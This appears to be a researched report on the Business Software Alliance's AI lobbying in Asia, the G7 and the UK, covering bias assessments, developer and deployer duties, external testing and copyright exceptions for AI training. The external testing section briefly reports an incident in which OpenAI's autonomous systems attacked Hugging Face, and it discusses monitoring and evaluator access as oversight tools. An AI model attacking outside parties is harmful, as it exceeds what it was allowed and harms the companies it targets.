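# BSA's international AI policy work beyond the EU

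## What BSA is and what it asked governments for up to 2022

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association of companies that make enterprise software (software for organisations, such as cloud storage, customer management and security tools). Founded in 1988 and based in Washington, DC, it lobbies governments in more than 20 markets in the US, Europe and Asia. In its filings from 2022 to 2024 it called itself BSA | The Software Alliance. Its members build artificial intelligence into products that they sell across borders, so AI rules in countries such as India, Japan and South Korea affect them as well as US rules. By the end of 2022 BSA had settled on a short list of requests, which it has since made to one government after another.

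### Members, money and methods

BSA (2026) listed 47 members in comments to the Japanese government in August 2026. They include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Salesforce, Cisco and Adobe, as well as OpenAI and Cohere, which are known mainly for building AI models. Google, Meta and Anthropic are not on the list. Google belongs to a different trade group, ITI, which Anthropic left in September 2026 after a disagreement over bills on AI chips, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI belongs to both groups. BSA speaks for a large part of the AI industry, but most of its members sell software and cloud services to other businesses.

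The model makers Cohere and OpenAI joined BSA after it had fixed its positions on AI. BSA's *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023), dated November, lists neither as a member. BSA (2024) announced that Cohere had joined in May 2024. Chon (2024), in *BSA Announces OpenAI as Newest Member*, reported that OpenAI followed on 3 July, at a time when it wanted more influence in Washington.

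Members' dues provide a little over half of BSA's revenue. BSA's *Form 990*, the return that US non-profits file with the tax authority, reports revenue of $29.3 million for the year to September 2024, including $16.2 million in dues and $10.2 million from settlements. The settlements come from an older line of business, in which BSA pursues companies that run unlicensed software. It took about 3,200 such actions that year. BSA also defends text and data mining exceptions (copyright rules that let people copy works for computer analysis without permission), which is unusual for an organisation that earns about a third of its income this way. BSA is smaller than it was. ProPublica's *B S A Business Software Alliance*, a page that compiles the returns, puts its revenue at around $60 million a year for most of the 2010s and at $25.9 million in the year to September 2023.

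Abroad, BSA works mainly through written submissions. When a ministry or regulator opens a draft to public comment, BSA sends a letter that goes through the draft point by point and sometimes proposes replacement wording. BSA's own list of filings includes submissions in Japan, Korea, India, Australia, Vietnam, Singapore and Hong Kong, and a much larger number of letters to American lawmakers. The list is incomplete, as it omits the October 2022 submission in India that this section draws on.

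Staff follow up on the letters in person. In the August 2026 comments, BSA mentioned recently meeting the secretariat of Japan's intellectual property headquarters and explaining its views at a session of a government study group. It has an office in Tokyo, and in 2018 it also listed offices in Singapore, India, South Korea and the UK. A senior director runs policy for the Asia-Pacific region. BSA also holds events. In the year to September 2024, it paid a public relations firm in Japan $416,661.

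### The 2021 framework on bias

BSA's requests on AI draw a good deal on its June 2021 paper *Confronting Bias*. *Confronting Bias* sets out a method for finding and reducing bias in AI systems, which it defines as unjustifiably worse outcomes for members of particular demographic groups. One of its examples is a system that hospitals used to decide which patients needed urgent care, based on their past healthcare costs. Minority patients had historically had less access to care, so their past costs were low for how ill they were, and the system put healthier white patients ahead of them.

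Faults of this kind can enter when a team defines the problem, collects data or picks variables, or after release, when the system is used on people unlike those in the training data. A single test before sale will therefore miss some of them. There is also no one agreed test. BSA cited the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, which no system can satisfy all at once. BSA proposed a process in which staff record, at each stage, what they chose, why, who could be harmed and what they did about it. For high-risk systems, senior managers decide whether to go ahead.

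The technical point is sound. It also suits the industry, because a regulator who cannot set a pass mark has to rely on the company's judgement about which measure of fairness fits. But BSA (2021) went beyond voluntary good practice and, with the framework, called on governments to pass laws requiring private companies, including BSA's own members, to carry out impact assessments on high-risk uses of AI. An impact assessment is a documented internal review of a system's risks and the steps taken against them.

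### Six standing requests

Sixteen months later, BSA made the requests together in a submission to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). TRAI had published a consultation paper on AI and big data in August 2022, and BSA (2022) replied on 14 October. BSA argued that each request would benefit the public. It said little about what its members stood to gain, which has to be inferred from what they sell.

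**Risk-based rules** impose heavier duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. BSA wanted legal duties only for uses with serious consequences for a person's life, such as access to credit or healthcare, or with a significant risk of physical harm, and only where existing law left a demonstrated gap. It argued publicly that people should have the same protection whether a person or a machine decides, and that heavy duties on harmless systems hold back useful ones. Telecom companies use AI for traffic engineering, threat detection and predictive maintenance, and BSA saw no reason to regulate all of these alike. Limiting duties to high-risk uses would also leave much of its members' ordinary business software free of these duties. In its 2021 framework, BSA gave the example of a program that identifies the fonts in a document, which might not need a full assessment.

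**Separate duties for developers and deployers** follow from the same reasoning. A developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and a deployer is the one that uses it. BSA's principle is that a duty should fall on whoever can best see and reduce a risk, so that the duty protects someone. Its members often build systems that banks, hospitals and employers use, and the principle shields them from liability for what those customers do.

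On **impact assessments**, BSA asked for less in Delhi than it had in 2021. It asked TRAI for approaches that "provide incentives to adopt" them for particularly high-risk uses, and did not repeat its call for a legal requirement. It still argued publicly that a company that must write down its risks is more likely to find them before anyone is hurt. Its members' commercial interest is mixed. Assessments cost money, but companies perform them in-house, and BSA offered them as an alternative to prescriptive technical requirements. In its 2023 G7 comments, BSA asked that assessments stay confidential, with access for regulators during investigations. Members also have a reason to want some visible safeguard, because customers have to trust the AI they buy, as BSA itself said in January 2022.

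BSA's fourth request was for India to use **international standards**. If India needed technical standards for AI, BSA wanted it to rely primarily on those of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). BSA argued that these standards are based on consensus and make systems easier to trust and compare. A vendor can then engineer and test a product once.

**Interoperable rules** extend this idea from engineering to law. They are national rules similar enough that one compliance programme can satisfy several of them. BSA urged TRAI to reuse the AI definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and to align with the OECD's recommendation on AI. It said this would help Indian companies, which need foreign markets to grow. That is a fair argument for an Indian exporter, but the saving is larger for a company that already sells in 20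 countries. BSA also didn't mention that a state that borrows its definitions has less room to write rules for its own circumstances.

The last of the six is the **free movement of data**. BSA opposes data localisation, a legal duty to store or process data inside a country. It told TRAI that AI systems learn from data gathered in many places, that foreign companies develop many of the analytics tools used in India and deliver them over the cloud, and that Indian developers need data transfers too. Cloud providers have a stake in this because localisation can oblige them to run separate facilities in each country for work they would otherwise pool. BSA devotes much more effort to the subject in 2025 and 2026.

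Two other requests in the Indian filing show BSA's commercial interest more openly. BSA asked the government not to favor domestic AI products in its purchasing and not to force companies to share data, though it wanted the government to open its own non-sensitive data to everyone. It argued that favoring domestic products would deny agencies the best products and local firms the chance to work with global leaders. BSA's members, mostly foreign suppliers in India, would be the first to lose from such a preference.

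Only the first three requests come from the bias framework, a guide to management inside a company with no chapter on trade, standards or data flows. The data requests come from separate BSA papers, including a June 2020 open data agenda that the Indian filing cites. Little in the six requests is specific to India or telecoms. In September 2022 BSA had already asked the US standards agency, NIST, to say more about impact assessments and the roles of developers and deployers.

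### A bank loan, worked through

BSA's favourite example of the two roles is a loan. In its short March 2023 paper *AI Developers and Deployers*, a software company builds a system that sorts loan applications, and a bank uses it to help decide which to approve. The two companies divide knowledge, control and duties as follows.

| | Software company (developer) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Can know | The training data, how features of the system work, its known limitations | Who applies, who gets a loan, what applicants complain about, how the system performs in practice |
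| Can control | Design, and testing before sale | Whether and how to use the system, human oversight, the decision itself |
| Would have to document | Intended purpose, limitations, training data, testing before sale, specific high risks and the steps against them | Its own purpose, notices to applicants, any evaluation of the system, specific high risks and the steps against them, monitoring after launch |

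How much responsibility BSA would give each company depends on the product. Under the 2021 framework, the developer has most of the responsibility for a ready-made model that every customer receives unchanged. The two share it if the bank retrains the model on its own data, and the bank has the larger part if the developer builds a model to order from the bank's data. BSA shifted the emphasis towards the customer in its Indian filing, stressing that the developer of a general-purpose tool often cannot know how a customer will use it, so the deployer is best placed to deal with the risk.

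A lending example shows how the scheme would work. BSA noted in 2021 that whether someone owns a Mac or a PC may help to predict whether they will repay a loan, but that Mac ownership also correlates closely with race. If a developer uses this variable in its model, under BSA's method it should notice the correlation and keep the variable only if it has a strong logical link to repayment. Income has such a link, but shoe size, another of BSA's examples, does not. If the developer misses the problem, the bank has a second chance to catch it after launch, when it should notice that refusals fall more heavily on one group.

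Suppose the developer has no data on race, which BSA acknowledged is sometimes the case, and so finds no bias to report. The bank relies on the developer's documents. Months later it sees that its refusals are skewed, but it cannot tell which variable is responsible. Both companies have kept proper records, and each can use them to blame the other for the harm to a refused applicant. TRAI had raised a similar concern in its consultation paper about unclear liability between vendors, operators and users of "black box" algorithms.

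BSA partly addresses this. Under its framework, companies should record who is responsible for a system's outputs and how someone can review its decisions, and deployers should offer an appeal when a decision matters. That at least lets the applicant appeal to the bank, though an appeal may reverse one refusal without fixing the model used for later applications. BSA also proposed to TRAI that duties and the liabilities attached to them fall on the entity best placed to identify and reduce the risk. That rule works poorly when each company has only half of the knowledge needed to do so. A legislature could make both companies answerable to the applicant and let them divide the cost by contract, but BSA's rule leans toward holding one of them responsible.

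Longer supply chains make the problem harder. In 2026, BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* added a third role, the integrator, which builds another company's model into its own application. BSA wrote that companies in each of the three roles usually can't see directly what the others do. It used this to argue for fitting duties to roles, but it is an equally good argument for naming one company that must answer to the person harmed.

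### How to judge influence

BSA's filings show what it asked for. If a government later adopts a matching rule, that doesn't prove BSA influenced it, because the government could have had other reasons. For example, BSA urged India to follow the OECD's recommendation on AI, but an Indian official could have used that document without BSA's prompting. A match is weaker evidence of influence when the request is vague, and "risk-based" is a very vague request.

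Two kinds of evidence suggest that BSA's requests caused a change in policy. One is the government's own account, such as a published reply to comments in which officials say what they changed and why. The other is a traceable edit, where BSA proposes different wording for a draft and the next draft uses it. Small, unusual requests are the most useful for this. In August 2026 BSA asked Japan to review its generative AI code every five years instead of every year. If the final text included that interval, few people would think it was a coincidence, although another group might have asked for it too.

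BSA's own reports of success are weaker evidence. In the same letter, it wrote that the amended Japanese code had taken its recommendations into consideration, including a clarification that the code is not legally binding. BSA knew what it had asked for and had met the officials, but it also has members who pay for results and good reason to be gracious to a ministry. Its statement is therefore worth checking against the drafts. Comparing drafts will still miss some influence, because officials may drop a clause after a meeting, before anyone outside has seen it.

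## The G7 and OECD processes and the first national guidelines, from 2023

Since 2023, BSA has relied on two voluntary international texts in its letters on AI. One is a set of AI principles from the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. The other is a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 published in October 2023. BSA welcomed them because governments that copy the same text end up with similar rules. But it also asked for changes to the G7's text, and those requests show more precisely than its general statements which duties it opposes.

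### The OECD principles

The OECD's council adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019. It was the first standard on AI agreed between governments, and the G20 drew its own AI principles from it a month later. It sets out five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI: benefits for people and the planet, respect for human rights (including fairness and privacy), transparency, safety, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on research, access to data and computing, regulation, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD regards it as a political commitment and expects the governments that sign up to do their best to follow it. By July 2021, 46 governments had signed up, according to *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules run by the law firm White & Case.

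The current OECD recommendation matches several of BSA's standing requests. The OECD holds organisations accountable "based on their roles" and favours global technical standards reached by consensus. In May 2024 it put more weight on interoperable rules, citing the growing number of national AI policies. Other passages go further than BSA usually does, saying that organisations should keep their datasets and decisions traceable and give people harmed by an AI system enough information to challenge its output. A government that took BSA's advice and aligned with the whole recommendation would take on these passages too.

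BSA cites the OECD's work in letters to governments, but none of the filings described here is addressed to the OECD. In its 2023 post *Hiroshima AI Process*, BSA named the G7 and the OECD as sources of the definitions it wants governments to share.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, mainly in response to generative AI. BSA applauded the move at once, and its vice president Aaron Cooper said that members wanted guardrails "especially centering around high-risk forms of AI used in consequential decisions", such as those on loans or jobs.

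The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers of the most advanced models. Its list of risks begins with help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models, with bias and discrimination further down. BSA had built its AI policy around a framework on bias, so parts of its response read as an attempt to fit bias into rules written for a different kind of problem.

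The code has eleven actions, including testing, incident reporting, security and content labelling. The G7 asked organisations to follow them while governments develop more lasting rules, and left each country free to apply them in its own way. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared the code with G7 members' AI rules and found them highly compatible. Their proposed additions include a common vocabulary, which BSA also wants, and specific ways for people harmed by AI to get redress, which BSA did not ask the G7 for.

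Because the code is voluntary, the G7 asked the OECD to design a way to see whether anyone was using it. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the resulting reporting framework, which went through a pilot in mid-2024. Companies fill in an online form with structured questions on the eleven actions, such as how they assess risks and report incidents, so that readers can compare them. Companies report on themselves, so the framework is closer to a standard questionnaire than to an inspection. Amazon Web Services, Databricks, Microsoft and OpenAI, all BSA members in 2024, sat on the task force that advised on the framework, but BSA itself is not listed as a member.

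### BSA's comments on the eleven principles

BSA sent its comments on the G7's guiding principles for developers, which have the same eleven headings as the code, on 9 November 2023. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) gives 30 October as the date of publication, so BSA was asking for amendments to a finished text. Changes were still possible because the leaders' statement of the G7 (2023) included a promise to review and update both documents.

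BSA supported seven of the eleven principles, though it often added a request. The table compares its main requests with the version of the code that the G7 has online. The Commission's page still shows the original date, which suggests the wording has not changed since.

| BSA's request (principle) | Wording of the code | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit "advanced AI systems" to the most capable models that pose a high risk (all) | "The most advanced AI systems", with no threshold of risk | In part |
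| Use that term consistently (2) | Action 2 still refers to "AI systems" in general | No |
| Remove independent external testing (1) | "Diverse internal and independent external testing measures" | No |
| Separate the duties of developers and deployers (1, 2) | One list of actions, to apply "when and as applicable" | No |
| Keep reports of vulnerabilities confidential (2, 4) | Encourages "responsible disclosure" and protects intellectual property, but also wants relevant information shared with the public | In part |
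| Name impact assessments as a tool, and keep them confidential (5) | No mention of them; public reports should include details of risk evaluations | No |
| Limit content labels to images, audio and video (7) | Covers AI-generated content of any kind, "where technically feasible" | No |
| Delete the principle on data and intellectual property (11) | Still there | No |

Judging by the text, BSA changed nothing in the code. The partial matches involve wording that was there before BSA wrote. Principle 10, on international standards, also matches, but BSA "strongly" supported it as it stood.

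Some of BSA's requests had more merit than others. A clearer definition of "advanced AI systems" would have helped companies know whether the code applied to them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably kept the term loose so that it could adapt as models improved. But BSA's version also has a flaw. Developers find out how dangerous a model is largely by testing it, so if the code covered only high-risk models, they would have to decide whether a model was high-risk before running the tests needed to find out.

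BSA's request on roles is weakest for Principle 2, where BSA pressed it hardest. The principle deals with vulnerabilities and misuse after release, and BSA "strongly" recommended that it apply to the deployer and not to the developer, who generally can't see how a customer uses the product. That is often true of misuse. But in the same part of the letter, BSA defended the industry's practice of keeping a vulnerability quiet until a patch is ready, and the developer usually writes the patch. A bank that discovers a way around a model's safeguards can stop using the model, but it can't fix the model for every other customer.

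The practice of keeping a flaw confidential until it is fixed is sensible for ordinary security holes, since publishing one early helps attackers, but it works less well as a general rule for AI models. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit lab that tests AI systems, separates the two cases. Transluce warns developers in advance about security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly by the existence of a specific and feasible technical fix. It classes most of the problems it studies as behavioural flaws, which include patterns that make a system unreliable or bad for its users' wellbeing. Many of these have no patch to wait for, so a rule against publishing before a fix could keep them from the public permanently.

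On Principle 11, BSA argued that laws on personal data and intellectual property already exist, and that a new principle would imply that companies had no such duties before. The same argument would apply to Principle 6 on security, which BSA supported even though it noted elsewhere in the letter that security laws exist too. The G7 had also addressed the concern by ending the action with a reminder to comply with applicable law. BSA also did not want developers to disclose their datasets, which may contain proprietary information. This objection was probably more important commercially, but the G7's wording is mild, since transparency is only one of several measures that companies "could" take.

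### External testing and trade secrets

Of BSA's requests, the one to remove external testing looks worst in hindsight. BSA argued that outside testing raises concerns about trade secrets, and that a company can get the benefit without the risk by using employees who are independent of the team that built the system. It accepted that a company might choose outside testers, but opposed the G7 recommending them as a general measure.

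A separate internal team is worth having because people who did not build a model have less reason to overlook its faults. But the team answers to the same management as the builders, and people outside the company still have to rely on the company's own account of the results. OpenAI, which joined BSA in 2024, wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments help validate safety claims and "protect against blind spots".

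Companies have also protected their secrets by contract. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and used the model through an online interface, so it could question the model and read its raw written reasoning without holding a copy. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published.

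Five months later OpenAI went further. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, it announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its safety work from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement:

- Transluce's staff work on site for six weeks, with access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to unpublished internal tests.
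- OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access. It covers the computing costs but pays no fee.
- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models.
- An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce may state publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

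These terms answer BSA's objection fairly directly. A developer worried about trade secrets can negotiate redactions instead of keeping testers out. The G7 had allowed for this in 2023, when it specified that testing should take place in secure environments. The code is also voluntary, and companies are to apply it in proportion to the risks. This weakens two replies BSA could make: that OpenAI acted voluntarily, which BSA's letter never opposed, and that a smaller developer would struggle to host four teams of assessors.

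The agreements do show that secrecy causes problems even when outsiders get access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the assessors credible and their work valuable, but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

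Outside evaluators now want more than the G7 recommended. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is developing the model or using it internally. Apollo cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which outsiders can't judge by questioning the model. BSA's 2023 proposal would have left the assessment of all these risks and procedures to internal staff.

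### From safety to adoption

By 2025 the G7 had shifted its attention towards getting businesses and governments to use AI. Its leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity with an "AI Adoption Roadmap", which suited BSA much better than the code had. Computer Weekly's *A G7 AI roadmap lacking IP protection is one with potholes* quotes BSA calling it "a welcome focus for G7 leaders" and offering its members' help to carry it out.

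The magazine criticized the statement for not mentioning copyright or intellectual property, and found BSA's support for AI training on other people's work ironic. Two years earlier, BSA had asked the G7 to drop intellectual property from its AI principles, so the omission suited it. There is no evidence that BSA caused the omission, and the code still includes its action on intellectual property.

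The Hiroshima process has meanwhile grown more in membership than in binding force. Japan launched a Friends Group of supportive governments in May 2024, with 49 countries and regions. By the time of its action plan of 16 March 2026, the group had grown to 66, along with 38 partner organisations (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The plan lists actions that members and partners have volunteered to take.

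BSA appears under "Sharing the knowledge on the deployment of AI", alongside Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. Its contribution is the Global Enterprise AI Adoption Agenda, a set of policy recommendations it had already launched at events in several markets. BSA does not appear under the group study on interoperability, which compares the Hiroshima framework with other rules. Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea lead that study. The regulator offered to help compare the G7 code with South-East Asia's AI guide, and the school plans a working paper on how the reporting framework fits the way schools govern AI.

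BSA still asks for interoperable rules in its letters. Those requests depend on detailed comparison, and the study was a chance to do some of it, but BSA offered its existing recommendations instead.

### The same requests in Tokyo, Canberra and London

Within months, BSA took its G7 requests to national consultations, first in Japan. The Japanese communications and economy ministries had copied the Hiroshima principles and code into their draft AI Guidelines for Business, so BSA could comment on the same text again. Its comments of 19 February 2024 repeated most of its G7 letter almost word for word, including the requests to remove external testing and to drop the section on data and intellectual property (BSA, 2024).

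BSA also asked the ministries to change the draft's definition of an AI system, which was one able to "operate and learn" through use. It wanted them to use the OECD's definition, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Read literally, the OECD's definition is broader, since it includes systems that stop learning once they are on sale. BSA evidently cared more about using the same definition everywhere than about keeping it narrow.

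BSA asked the ministries to distinguish high-risk uses from others, and to recommend that companies assess the high-risk uses and publicly affirm that they have done so. It also wanted the guidelines to cover customisable AI and put more of the responsibility on the customer, much as it had argued in India.

BSA made a new argument about audits. The draft let companies choose between in-house staff and external auditors to check their AI management systems, the internal rules and processes for governing AI. BSA wanted the external option removed because, without mature standards, two auditors might measure the same company against different benchmarks. This objection is stronger than the one about trade secrets, and OpenAI's 2026 remark about the lack of standards lends it some support. But the ISO had published a standard for these management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, as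 Habuka and Socol de la Osa note. Few auditors can have had much experience with it two months later, but that was more a reason to be cautious about audits than to remove an optional one. The ministries issued their final guidelines in April 2024.

BSA tailored its submission less in Australia. On 3 May 2024 BSA (2024) sent a two-page letter, with existing papers attached, to a Senate committee studying the opportunities and effects of AI adoption. The main attachment repeats BSA's standing requests and also calls for testing of high-risk systems. BSA also returned to supporting legal requirements for impact assessments on high-risk AI, after asking only for incentives in India in 2022. Parts of the package were plainly written for US policymakers, such as the advice to Congress on digital replicas of artists, which says that any new right should respect the First Amendment. The letter already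 lists OpenAI as a member, two months before the July announcement that Chon reported.

In August 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), held a consultation on who is responsible for personal data when one company builds a generative model and another uses it. The consultation was a test of whether BSA's view of roles fit existing UK law, which distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to process the data, from a processor, who acts on a controller's instructions and has lighter duties. BSA (2024) responded on 18 September.

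The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* records 16 responses, four of them from industry groups, and summarises the arguments without naming BSA. Technology companies and trade bodies generally argued that developers are only processors once a customer is using the model, because they have too little control at that stage. This is close to the position BSA had taken with the G7 and Japan.

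The ICO rejected it, reasoning that when a developer keeps its model closed and sells access, the developer's earlier choices about training data, design and safeguards affect what happens to personal data later, and the customer may have little real control. The two companies are then likely to be joint controllers. They can agree on who does what, so joint control doesn't mean equal responsibility for everything. But a contract between them does not override the ICO's finding on who actually controls the processing.

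## Copyright and AI training in five countries, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 BSA asked the G7 to drop its principle on data and intellectual property. Since then it has taken the issue to national governments, which can change the law. It mainly asks them to let companies train AI on copyrighted works without the owners' permission. Japan already allowed much of this, so BSA has mostly defended the existing law there. In the UK, India and Australia it wanted a new copyright exception, and in South Korea it opposed a duty to disclose training data.

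### What the two sides disagree about

To train a model, a developer copies a very large number of works. Software then breaks them into short pieces, converts the pieces into numbers and calculates how they relate to each other. In comments to the Japanese government, BSA (2026) argued that this process extracts statistical patterns, which copyright doesn't protect, and that nobody enjoys the works as a reader or viewer would. In BSA's view, the law should therefore permit training and address infringement in a model's output. If an output is too close to an existing work, the owner should have full remedies, and a court can consider how similar the two are, who wrote the prompt and with what intent.

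BSA's argument has a sound basis, because copyright protects expression and not facts or ideas. But BSA went too far when it also called training data "legally irrelevant" to infringement. Training starts with copying, which copyright law controls, so developers need an exception. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Inoue, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Japan, where training involves reproduction and may infringe unless an exception covers it.

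Rights holders object that BSA's approach lets developers train AI on their work without consent or payment, and leaves them competing with the resulting models. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that many in the creative industries fear this unpaid training and direct competition. Checking outputs for infringement doesn't prevent the competition, because a model can take commissions from an illustrator without producing a picture close enough to the illustrator's work to infringe.

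On paying copyright holders, BSA points to the licensing deals that AI companies already sign. But it told the UK government that some of these deals cover content that would "otherwise be inaccessible", and others cover uses that copyright would not permit. This is consistent with a complaint that Japan's newspaper publishers made to a government panel in April 2026. They said that a company that can collect articles without permission has little reason to sign a contract, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026). A broad exception would increase the amount of material that developers could use without a contract.

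### The UK consultation

UK law already had an exception for non-commercial research, so the consultation that opened in December 2024 was mainly about commercial training. The government set out four options:

- **Option 0:** leave the law as it is.
- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases.
- **Option 2:** create a broad data mining exception.
- **Option 3:** create an exception that owners can opt out of, with transparency measures. The government preferred this one at first.

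BSA (2025) replied on 25 February, the deadline, and chose option 2. It said the exception would lower costs for small companies and attract investment. It also predicted, without citing a source, "tens or hundreds of millions of new jobs" from access to publicly available data.

BSA was happy for copyright owners to use machine-readable signals on their websites to opt out of AI training, but it did not want those signals to have legal force. It described an opt-out as one person's untested preference, unlike a court's finding of ownership and infringement. This objection is odd, since an author doesn't normally need a court judgment to refuse permission to copy a book. BSA added that companies would respect the signals anyway, to keep creators' trust and protect their own reputations. But the Japanese publishers reported that some AI companies had ignored robots.txt, the file that lists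 what crawlers may collect from a website, while others had hidden their crawlers' names or obtained the articles through third parties.

BSA also argued that the UK's opt-out would be stricter than the EU's, under which a developer can still rely on other exceptions after an owner opts out. It recommended a version closer to the EU's that did not create "a right to prevent training". These two aims are hard to combine, because once an owner opts out of the mining exception, a developer with no other exception needs permission.

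BSA opposed any government role in licensing. It particularly objected to letting collecting societies, which license the works of many owners together, opt out on their members' behalf. Such a society may not know exactly which works it represents, and some of its members may not mind their work being analysed. On disclosure, BSA rejected a full inventory of training data as expensive and a threat to trade secrets. It offered a general description that would name large collections, along with information about the crawlers used. It was more guarded in Tokyo fourteen months later, when it was asked about publishing crawlers' identifiers and said it was still checking with companies what they could disclose.

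The government received 11,520 responses, most of them reflecting the views of rights holders. Many repeated or built on template letters, so the total partly measures how well the creative industries organised. Most respondents rejected option 3. Creators thought opting out would be impractical, while some AI developers and researchers thought the option was more restrictive than the rules in other countries.

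In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred option 3. It did not adopt option 2 either, and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would work. It found no consensus and was unsure how much reform would increase AI investment, the main benefit BSA had promised.

BSA therefore helped defeat an option it disliked, along with thousands of people who had other objections, but it did not get the option it wanted. The government came closer to BSA's position on smaller points. It decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now, and to develop best practice on transparency with industry before considering legislation. It also proposed to end copyright protection for computer-generated works with no human author, protection that BSA had called unnecessary. Most people who answered that question agreed with BSA, so the proposal is weak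 evidence of its influence.

### What Article 30-4 permits

Japan has had a text and data mining exception since 2009, earlier than any other country, according to Ueno in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*. The exception is now in Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act. According to Inoue and colleagues, the article allows the use of works for information analysis, including AI training, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work and the use stays within what the analysis requires. Under a proviso, the use must also not unreasonably prejudice the copyright holder's interests.

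BSA told the Japanese government in January 2026 that the article "explicitly permits" copying for information analysis, but mentioned only the first two of its three conditions. In August BSA again left out the third condition and called the text "clear and unambiguous". That description is hard to defend because the rule depends on whether harm is unreasonable. Ueno discusses two contested cases under the proviso, which are training aimed at a particular creator's works and the use of databases made for data mining.

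Under guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, a developer who wants both to analyse works and to reproduce their expression does not meet the purpose condition, so the exception doesn't apply. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) gives the example of training a model further on a small set of works so that its outputs show their creative expression. Imitating a creator's style is not in itself an infringement.

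BSA's description is reasonable for ordinary training on a broad collection of works, but not for all training. The conditions also undermine its claim that inputs don't matter, because an owner has to know something about the training data to find out whether a developer copied a protected database or focused on one artist. BSA knows the guidance well. It commented on a draft in February 2024, and in August 2026 suggested that the government confirm the guidance was unchanged.

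CODA, which fights piracy of Japanese content abroad, told the April panel that foreign companies were reading Article 30-4 too broadly. In its tests of earlier AI systems, typing the name of the cartoon character Doraemon produced nothing, but different wording produced the character as often as the testers liked. These results alone don't show that the training was illegal. One panel member also questioned whether Japanese law applies when a company trains its model in another country.

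### Japan's code for generative AI

Article 30-4 does not require a developer to disclose what it trained on. In December 2025 the government's intellectual property secretariat proposed to fill that gap with a comply-or-explain code, under which a company follows each principle or publicly explains why it does not.

Under Principle 1, companies publish an outline of their models, training data, crawlers and measures to protect intellectual property. Under Principle 2, people who are taking or preparing legal action, and their lawyers, can give a company a web address and ask whether its training data included material from there. Principle 3 gives a similar right to a user who notices that something they made with the AI resembles existing content.

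BSA's January comments were among 2,161 that the government received. BSA asked it to state that the code was not binding, protect trade secrets and security tools, apply the code to fewer companies, and delete Principles 2 and 3. BSA also objected to a plan to offer incentives in government projects. It argued that these would make a voluntary code compulsory in practice, a fair concern for companies that sell to the state.

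BSA gave several reasons for deleting the two principles:

- A model does not store its training data, so nobody can trace an output back to one web address.
- Courts can judge infringement from the output, and Japanese civil procedure already provides ways to obtain evidence.
- People who are only "preparing" a case could make speculative requests.
- Attackers could learn which of their sites a security company had used to train its defences.

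The code would require a company to say whether an address was in its training data. The company could answer from its records, if it had kept them, without examining the model. BSA's first reason is about identifying which address led to a particular output, which the code does not require. When a panel member asked in April whether answering was impossible or only difficult, BSA repeated that tracing content back to an address was impossible because the model doesn't hold the data.

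The panel was more divided on the second. One member, Okumura, pointed out that a final decision on whether an output infringes can depend on what went into the model. Another, Tamura, agreed with BSA that the law should focus on outputs, and thought Principle 3 added little because Japanese courts already infer copying from unnecessary similarity. But he didn't accept that each work's small contribution settled the matter, since a model may learn from many pictures of Doraemon and depend heavily on them as a group. He would have kept something like Principle 2.

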